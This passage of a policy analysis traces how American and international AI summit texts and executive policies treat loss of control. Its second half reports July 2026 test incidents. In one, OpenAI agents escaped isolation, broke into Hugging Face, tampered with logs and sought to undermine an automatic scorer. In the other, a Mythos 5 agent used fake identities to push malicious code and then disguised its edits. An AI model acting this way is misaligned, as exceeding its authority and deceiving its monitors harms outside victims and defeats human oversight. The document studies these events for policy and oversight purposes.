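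She was less balanced about what other countries should do. At the end of her speech, she asked every country to commit to preventing misuse and keeping dangerous technology out of "the wrong hands", but a country could do both and still lose control of its own systems.

The speeches don't contradict each other, and they may differ because Harris was addressing the public and Raimondo a room of ministers and AI companies. Still, Harris, the administration's most prominent speaker, left out half of the description of the risk that the administration had agreed to in writing.

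### Three sets of signatories in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders, ministers and companies signed separate texts, and only the ministers' text covered loss of control.

The leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, issued the Seoul Declaration on the first day of the summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text, which refers to a "broad range of risks" without naming misuse, deception or loss of control. The declaration addresses self-replication only indirectly, by supporting putting into practice the G7's Hiroshima code, which asks developers to consider the risk of models copying themselves.

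In an annex, the same leaders agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They would share information about models, monitor incidents and perhaps write evaluations together. They also said they intended to use shared scientific assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide their policies, where appropriate. The Trump administration later declined to back that report.

The ministers met the next day. According to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU took part, including the United States but not China. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation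 conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

The ministers' wording is the strongest language on autonomous misbehaviour that the United States accepted at any of the summits, and it fixes two problems with the 2023 order's definition. It makes clear that the model itself does the evading, which the order left ambiguous between the model and a person using it. It also includes propensity, whereas the order's definition depends on high performance. The ministers' wording therefore plainly covers Cedar, the invented model that moved money without approval and falsified the log, however unskilled it was.

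The condition about permission is also sensible, because engineers routinely copy models and some will have agents do it for them. But it makes the risk harder to test. When evaluators instruct a model to copy itself, as in *RepliBench*, they have given it permission, so the result is evidence of the capability but not of the behaviour the ministers described.

Besides evasion of oversight, the only severe risk they described in detail was help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They did not mention cyberattacks, which appear in almost every American list of dangers.

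The ministers were much vaguer about what they would do in response. They said it was important to gather more data on highly capable agents and acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems. They also hoped to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds, which is a generous reading because the ministers did not promise any thresholds or proposals.

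### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies made their own commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai also signed, although the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement. The US government was not a party to the commitments, but they give it a role as the "home government" of the American companies.

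In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. It would assess its models against those thresholds before release and, as appropriate, during training. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Home governments might help set the thresholds and could receive details too sensitive to publish.

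In Seoul, the companies did not name any severe risk, whether loss of control, self-replication or weapons. They agreed what to do about an intolerable risk but left each company to decide which risks counted, so a company could comply in full with a framework that covered only weapons and hacking. By contrast, the companies that made the July 2023 pledges to the White House promised to look for self-replication but did not agree what to do if they found it.

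The commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic changed its approach in October 2024, when it downgraded self-replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint", and again in February 2026, when it withdrew its binding promise to halt development if safety measures fell behind. Changing which capabilities count is easy to reconcile with the Seoul text, but withdrawing the promise to halt is much harder, because the companies' firmest commitment at Seoul was to stop work on a model whose risks cannot be reduced.

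### Whether Washington used the same words at home

No American policy document before or after Seoul appears to combine everything in the ministers' paragraph on oversight. Parts of it appeared separately.

| What the ministers named | Closest US text at home | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evading oversight by deception | Human-control clause in the 2023 order | Concerns capability, and may mean helping a person |
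| Unauthorised replication | The order's interim list for company reports | Covers self-replication, but only in tests already run |
| Propensity to deceive | NIST's April 2024 draft guide to generative AI | NIST removed the passage in July |
| Misalignment | The same draft | NIST removed this too |
| Advanced agents | October 2024 national security memorandum | Tests for "malicious" autonomous behaviour; omits deception and replication |

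In May a US representative acknowledged in Seoul that preventing misalignment was a necessity. Nine weeks later NIST removed misalignment from its list of risks. NIST left the risk out of its guidance for now because the evidence was thin. The ministers in Seoul had responded to the same problem by calling for more evidence, though NIST may have seen no conflict between the two positions.

American officials did not use the stronger language in public either. As the summit opened, Raimondo released AISI's strategic vision and spoke of "very real dangers" if developers were irresponsible. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* does not mention models evading oversight, but it contains the most practical American contribution to the summit, a plan for a network of national AI safety institutes.

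The network first met in San Francisco that November, with institutes from nine countries and the European Commission. Raimondo told them that advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences, isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported. The same day, AISI announced its TRAINS taskforce, whose listed subjects did not include autonomy.

### Paris, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance attended France's AI Action Summit three weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 order. In his speech, transcribed as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He added that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

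Vance said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to be free from ideological bias, and that it should help workers rather than replace them. He also complained about European rules on online content and privacy, which he thought were especially hard on small companies.

The dangers Vance discussed came from governments. He argued that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to protect American technology "from theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from obtaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, much as Raimondo had at Bletchley. He did not discuss systems that might be dangerous no matter who used them.

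He also questioned the motives of those who asked for safety rules, arguing that when a dominant company requests regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. That is a good question to ask about a proposed licence that only rich companies could afford, but a weak argument about whether the risk exists, because many of the people warning about loss of control had no market share to protect. One was Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist who had published the first *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from about 100 experts, shortly before the summit.

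Towards the end of his speech, Vance softened his position. He said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters" and the focus should be on opportunity (quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). He did not specify which concerns he would keep.

### The declaration that Washington refused

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, but China signed it. The signatories totaled 61 countries and regional blocs, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

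Reuters noted that Washington gave no official explanation on the day for not signing the Paris declaration, and the Law Gazette reported that the US declined to set out its reasons. CSIS reported that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections are consistent with Vance's speech, where Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, also looked for the reasons. All of these reasons are reported or inferred, and none concerns loss of control.

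The objection is also unlikely to have been to wording on control, because the statement contained nothing equivalent to the Bletchley phrase. The closest it came was the aim of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Most of it dealt with access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, sustainability and cooperation between governments. The main practical steps were a platform for public-interest AI, work on AI's environmental impact and a network to study its effects on employment.

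Observers disagreed about whether the Paris summit's shift away from safety was a loss. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Many civil society groups were dismayed. CSIS found that loss of human control had been a particular focus of some unofficial events around the summit, while official documents and leaders' speeches played down safety. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit statement because it thought the text vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

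The US refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration is poor evidence of how it viewed loss of control. A government that took the risk more seriously than the French hosts did could also have refused, though there is no sign that this was the American reason. Vance's speech is better evidence, since he chose its subjects himself. It suggests that he gave loss of control low priority, but not that he thought it impossible. Five months later, the White House recommended federal research on AI control in its Action Plan.

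Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote in a letter that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Americans reportedly found the text too concerned with working through international bodies, whereas the British wanted it to be clearer about how global governance would work.

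Some doubted Britain's explanation for not signing the communique. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), but Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI thought alignment with the United States was part of the explanation. Britain's objection was about national security and did not mention control of AI systems, even though Britain had put that subject on the agenda at Bletchley.

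### The safety report and the New Delhi declaration

The countries at Bletchley had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* as a shared account of the evidence. The United States backed the first edition, which experts prepared largely while Biden was president. Bengio, who chaired both editions, confirmed that the United States declined to back the second, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, including China and Britain, nominated members of the second edition's advisory panel, but the United States did not.

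The US refusal to help review the report does not amount to disputing its findings, since the panel gave only technical feedback, the experts had the final say over the content, and neither the panel nor the report endorsed any particular policy. The panel's limited role also makes the refusal harder to explain as resistance to foreign regulation, which was Vance's complaint in Paris. In Seoul, the United States had affirmed that it intended to use such assessments to guide policy. By 2026 it was no longer helping to review the main assessment, which treats loss of control as a risk worth tracking and sets out the conditions under which it could occur.

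Later that month the United States did endorse the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, as did China and Britain. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. The declaration has seven pillars, including economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources, and secure and trusted systems, but none is specifically about control of AI systems.

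The signature shows that the administration did not object to summit declarations in general. This one stressed "respecting national sovereignty", which may have made it easier to accept than the Paris text. Neither the signature nor the refusal to sign in Paris is good evidence of how concerned the administration was about loss of control.

### What a signature required

None of these texts is a treaty, and no administration sent one to the Senate for approval. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which records member states' approval of the Paris statement, labels the statement an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also calls the New Delhi declaration non-binding.

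| Text | Adopted by | US | China | On control of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Evasion of oversight, replication, misalignment |
| Paris statement | 61 countries and blocs | No | Yes | None beyond "safe" and "trustworthy" |
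| New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | General wording on secure and trusted systems |

At Bletchley, the governments resolved to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. An administration could therefore have done nothing about loss of control and argued that action was not appropriate. The Seoul ministers "recognised" and "acknowledged" risks but did not agree to test any models for them. A US official who wanted to study deceptive models could cite these texts in a budget request, but could not use them to make a company cooperate.

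The promises of scientific cooperation had more effect. They helped bring about the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, in which the British institute supplied the tasks most relevant to loss of control. The United States might have arranged these tests without any summit, but Raimondo had announced the partnership at Bletchley, and the leaders in Seoul had agreed to consider this kind of joint work. The partnership continued after the refusal in Paris and the renaming of AISI, and in July 2026 the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

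The governments do not appear to have published any shared threshold for evasion of oversight, either before the Paris summit or since. The companies had a firmer deadline, and many of them published safety frameworks in time. CSIS noted, however, that none presented its framework at the summit, where they announced products instead.

### Human control in American and Chinese statements

By autumn 2026 the United States was discussing control of AI directly with China. After a summit in September, Washington announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without describing any. According to the Chinese account,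 the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks.

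The American and Chinese phrases sound alike but can refer to different problems. Suppose a navy uses an AI system to identify hostile ships, and an officer has to approve every missile. The officer controls the decision to fire, so the navy meets the rule that Bessent described. But if the system has learned to leave doubtful cases out of its reports, the officer is approving strikes based on misleading reports, and the navy has less control over the system than it believes. A rule about military decisions also doesn't apply to a company's accounting agent that copies itself to rented servers and keeps running after its owners try to stop it.

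Bessent's version continues earlier American policy. In her 2023 London speech, Harris announced that 30 more countries had joined US-backed principles on the military use of AI, which include legal review and respect for the laws of war. These are rules for the people who use a system. China's wording is broader and could also cover the accounting agent. But it comes from one government's account of a meeting, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries accepted in writing.

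The incident channel may be more useful than either phrase. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network without being told to, Chinese officials would at first see only an intrusion from the United States. US officials would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered it, and evidence to support that. It is not clear from the announcement whether the channel covers such a case.

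## Whether misuse definitions cover AI agents that act without authorisation

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the British government. The testers had set the agents hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the exercises. Almost every American list of misuse risks includes hacking, so the two cases are a good way to check whether policies written mainly with criminals in mind also cover a model that exceeds its instructions.

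### The breach of Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran them as agents in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. It turned some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to the company's technical report, the agents began getting around the isolation on 8 July, used login details they found exposed online and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve their exercises. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a prototype it never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few staff used the prototype, for research. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

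The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident with OpenAI's cooperation. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 had joined an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

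The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), they also reached five customer datasets, apparently because these looked related to the tests. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, though Dubach points out that this doesn't prove the agents saw nothing else.

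Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. The Center for AI Safety wrote that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Platformer, thinks most of them wanted information about the automatic scorer to find better ways to undermine it. If Cotra is right, most of the agents were trying to deceive their overseers, not just cheat on a test. Painter said the agents had also tried to interfere with logs, but the scorer never checked the records they were trying to disguise.

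OpenAI's conduct is also in dispute. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents disabled an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

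### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The British case began as a comparison of two simulated networks that agents had to break into. The UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

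In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm outside the test, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

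The institute had given the agent internet access, so it had not escaped. Nobody had told it to stay away from real people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved despite having everything they needed.

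Whether the agent knew that its targets were real is still disputed. The institute wrote in its incident report that it could not say when the agent understood this, or to what extent it believed the whole exercise was fictional, and that the evidence so far was mixed.

### The two cases under four policies

The table applies the July 2023 company pledge, the 2023 executive order, the 2025 Action Plan and the June 2026 order to both cases. It treats the 2023 order as if Trump had never revoked it.

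| Policy | OpenAI's prototype covered? | Mythos 5 covered? | Tests for unasked attacks? | Duty to report the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 pledge** | Probably not | Doubtful | Not specifically | None enforceable |
| **2023 order** | Yes, above the computing threshold | Yes, above the computing threshold | None required | Perhaps for OpenAI; probably not for Anthropic |
| **Action Plan** | If OpenAI shared it | If Anthropic shared it | At CAISI's discretion | None |
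| **2026 order** | If OpenAI volunteered it | If Anthropic volunteered it | None; measures cyber capability | None |

The companies that made the 2023 pledge promised detailed testing only for major public releases, which excludes a prototype kept for research. Mythos 5 is a borderline case because Anthropic offers it by invitation only, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The pledge's list of subjects fits the incidents better than its scope does. Besides hacking, the list included the effects of systems interacting or using tools, which would cover 1,200 agents sharing a message board. A company that followed this entry closely might have tested how many agents behave together. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments, but not to report any particular incident.

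The 2023 order would have covered the most. Its reporting duty applied to models in development, whether or not the company meant to release them, and both models would easily have met the definition's cyber example. The agents' tampering with records also closely fits the human-control clause, and they were clearly evading oversight themselves, not helping someone else do so. But the clause would have made no practical difference, because the models' hacking skill already met the definition.

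Under that order's interim list, OpenAI would have had to report the results of its hacking tests. It might also have had to report that the agents had attacked another company during one of them, depending on how broadly Commerce read "results". Under the quarterly schedule Commerce had proposed, officials might not have received the details until autumn. Anthropic would have had a stronger argument for not reporting, because the interim list covered tests "that the company has conducted" and a foreign government had conducted the test in its case.

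The Action Plan was in effect in July 2026, and both developers had testing agreements with CAISI. CAISI could have asked to see the prototype, but the plan did not require OpenAI to disclose that it existed.

Trump had signed the 2026 order by then, but agencies had until 1 August, after both incidents, to set up the review. If the review had been running, it would have suited Mythos 5 better than the 2023 pledge did, because the government gets access before a model is released to "trusted partners", such as the firms Anthropic invites. A company might never have volunteered a prototype that it didn't plan to release to partners. In either case, officials would have measured how well the model could hack.

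### Whether a cyber test is enough

A government can reasonably argue that it doesn't need a separate policy for agents that misbehave on their own, because a test of hacking ability gives the same warning whether a person or the agent would start the attack. Senator Maria Cantwell took a similar approach after the Hugging Face breach, saying that national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security should lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had similarly described the purpose of the June order as protection from "exploitation and cyberattacks by adversaries".

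The two cases support part of this argument. Both involved capable hackers, and a good cyber benchmark would probably have flagged them. Many defences also work when the attacker is unknown. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and the open-source maintainer could refuse bad code without knowing that a model had written it. Criminals are also likely to copy what the agents did. Michael Dalton, who presented OpenAI's findings at a security conference in August, warned that attackers would soon use groups of agents on purpose.

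The argument is weaker on what happens after the test. OpenAI and the British institute were already concerned enough about hacking to be running cyber tests when the attacks happened. A developer that finds a dangerous capability usually responds by screening requests, vetting customers and restricting access. These measures would have done little in July, because the testers had turned the screening off and there was no malicious customer to keep out. The testers needed tighter limits on what the agents could reach and someone to watch the agents as they worked, both of which the institute has since promised.

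A score for how well each model hacks would also have missed a difference between the models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs in the British test, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Even so, the difference would matter to someone choosing which model to leave unsupervised on a company's servers.

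Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it investigated other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. It found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both are propensities, as is failing to ask for help. In its review, METR found only three to six examples of agents in the OpenAI case even briefly considering whether to alert a person.

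The breach also supports the objection that a review before release comes too late. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by Secure AI Now, a group that campaigns for regulation, argues that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before the public sees them, and that no federal framework requires an independent assessment of the risks. The British case supports this objection less, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected customers. A review before that release could have caught the problem if the reviewers had tested for it.

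Both cases are limited evidence because the agents were working on hacking tasks with safeguards off, which is not how most customers use a model. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and the British institute sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a case from ordinary use, in which a man asked his agent to book him into a gym class and it hacked the gym's system and interfered with the waiting list. The harm was trivial, and a classified threshold for advanced cyber capabilities may well be too high to cover an agent capable of that kind of hack.

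The incidents show that an agent can cause the harm a misuse policy is meant to prevent even when nobody is misusing it. The British institute concluded that harm can arise "not only when people deliberately misuse publicly available models", but also when capable agents in internal or privileged settings exceed their authority. The incidents don't show a permanent loss of control. The British testers stopped their agents within an hour, and in both cases the agents were still pursuing the exercises they had been given.

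### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

On 30 September 2026 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on such agents, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify.

Hawley said developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that negligence and product liability law might already allow some claims, but that criminal law has a problem much like the one in misuse definitions. Many criminal statutes require proof that a person intended the act. Hugging Face's chief executive had said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it is hard to prosecute a break-in that no person meant to commit. Ohm suggested strict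 liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness, when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

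Other witnesses concentrated on detection. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluation throughout development, including of models used only inside a company, and wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off models were from communicating in a form people can't interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his opening statement that companies that automate their research will run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He put the chance of that automation arriving by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

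Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos brought the hearing back to misuse by telling the senators about someone who had used AI to attack the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The AI directed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed its default logins and the attempt failed. His example shows that Congress would need a policy on misuse even if no agent ever exceeded its instructions.

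Senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would help China. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, said companies may never disclose many of these incidents, which is a problem for any policy. OpenAI's breach became public partly because the victim had already announced it.

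Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident, as crash investigators can. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. METR's findings were damaging to the company, which suggests that the reviewers were independent, but another company could refuse to allow an examination.

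### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump had given his own answer the day before the hearing. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it contains for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

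- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
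- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

The cyber, biological and chemical risks are the same three that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned to CAISI in 2025. The wording on alignment and unintended hacking is new and covers autonomous misbehaviour more directly than either of the two orders that define categories of dangerous model.

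| | July 2023 pledge | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **First signatories** | Seven companies | Six companies |
| **Stage covered** | Before major public releases | Training and deployment |
| **Autonomous misbehaviour** | Capacity to self-replicate | Alignment; unintended hacking and access |
| **Who checks the company** | Nobody | External auditor and board committee |
| **Penalty** | None | None |

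The Accord suits the Hugging Face case better than the pledge does. It applies during training, so it should cover an unreleased prototype. Its second layer also addresses the failure at OpenAI, where a tool raised an alert but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how extensively the agents were communicating. It would have helped less in the British case, because a government ran the test and controlled the agent's internet access. Anthropic's part would have been to notice and correct the model's recklessness in training.

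The companies may not yet be able to keep one of its promises, which is to ensure that models don't hack into systems unasked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, under current methods, AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An auditor could therefore find that a company had every control in place and still conclude that it had not kept the promise.

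David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Supporters can fairly point out that three of the signatories had just disclosed incidents, and that the Accord was ready within weeks while Congress was still holding hearings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start". Basu described its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves", and Trump himself praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

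Trump also called the Accord "morally binding", meaning that it creates no legal requirement. A company that ignores it faces no fine. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires it to inform the government, the public or the owner of a system that an agent has broken into. Each company also hires its own auditor. A bipartisan House bill proposed in July would instead have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors and require developers of the most powerful models to submit to them, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The record of the 2023 pledge gives some reason to prefer a requirement, since Wang and colleagues found that the average signatory scored only 35% on red-teaming.

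In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the labs to report incidents and rogue behaviour, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This partly addresses Kim's earlier concern about hidden incidents, although the task force would still depend on companies to disclose them.

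On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed that minimum internal standards for those controls would be due by 31 January 2027, and that the board committees should aim to have met by then, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.
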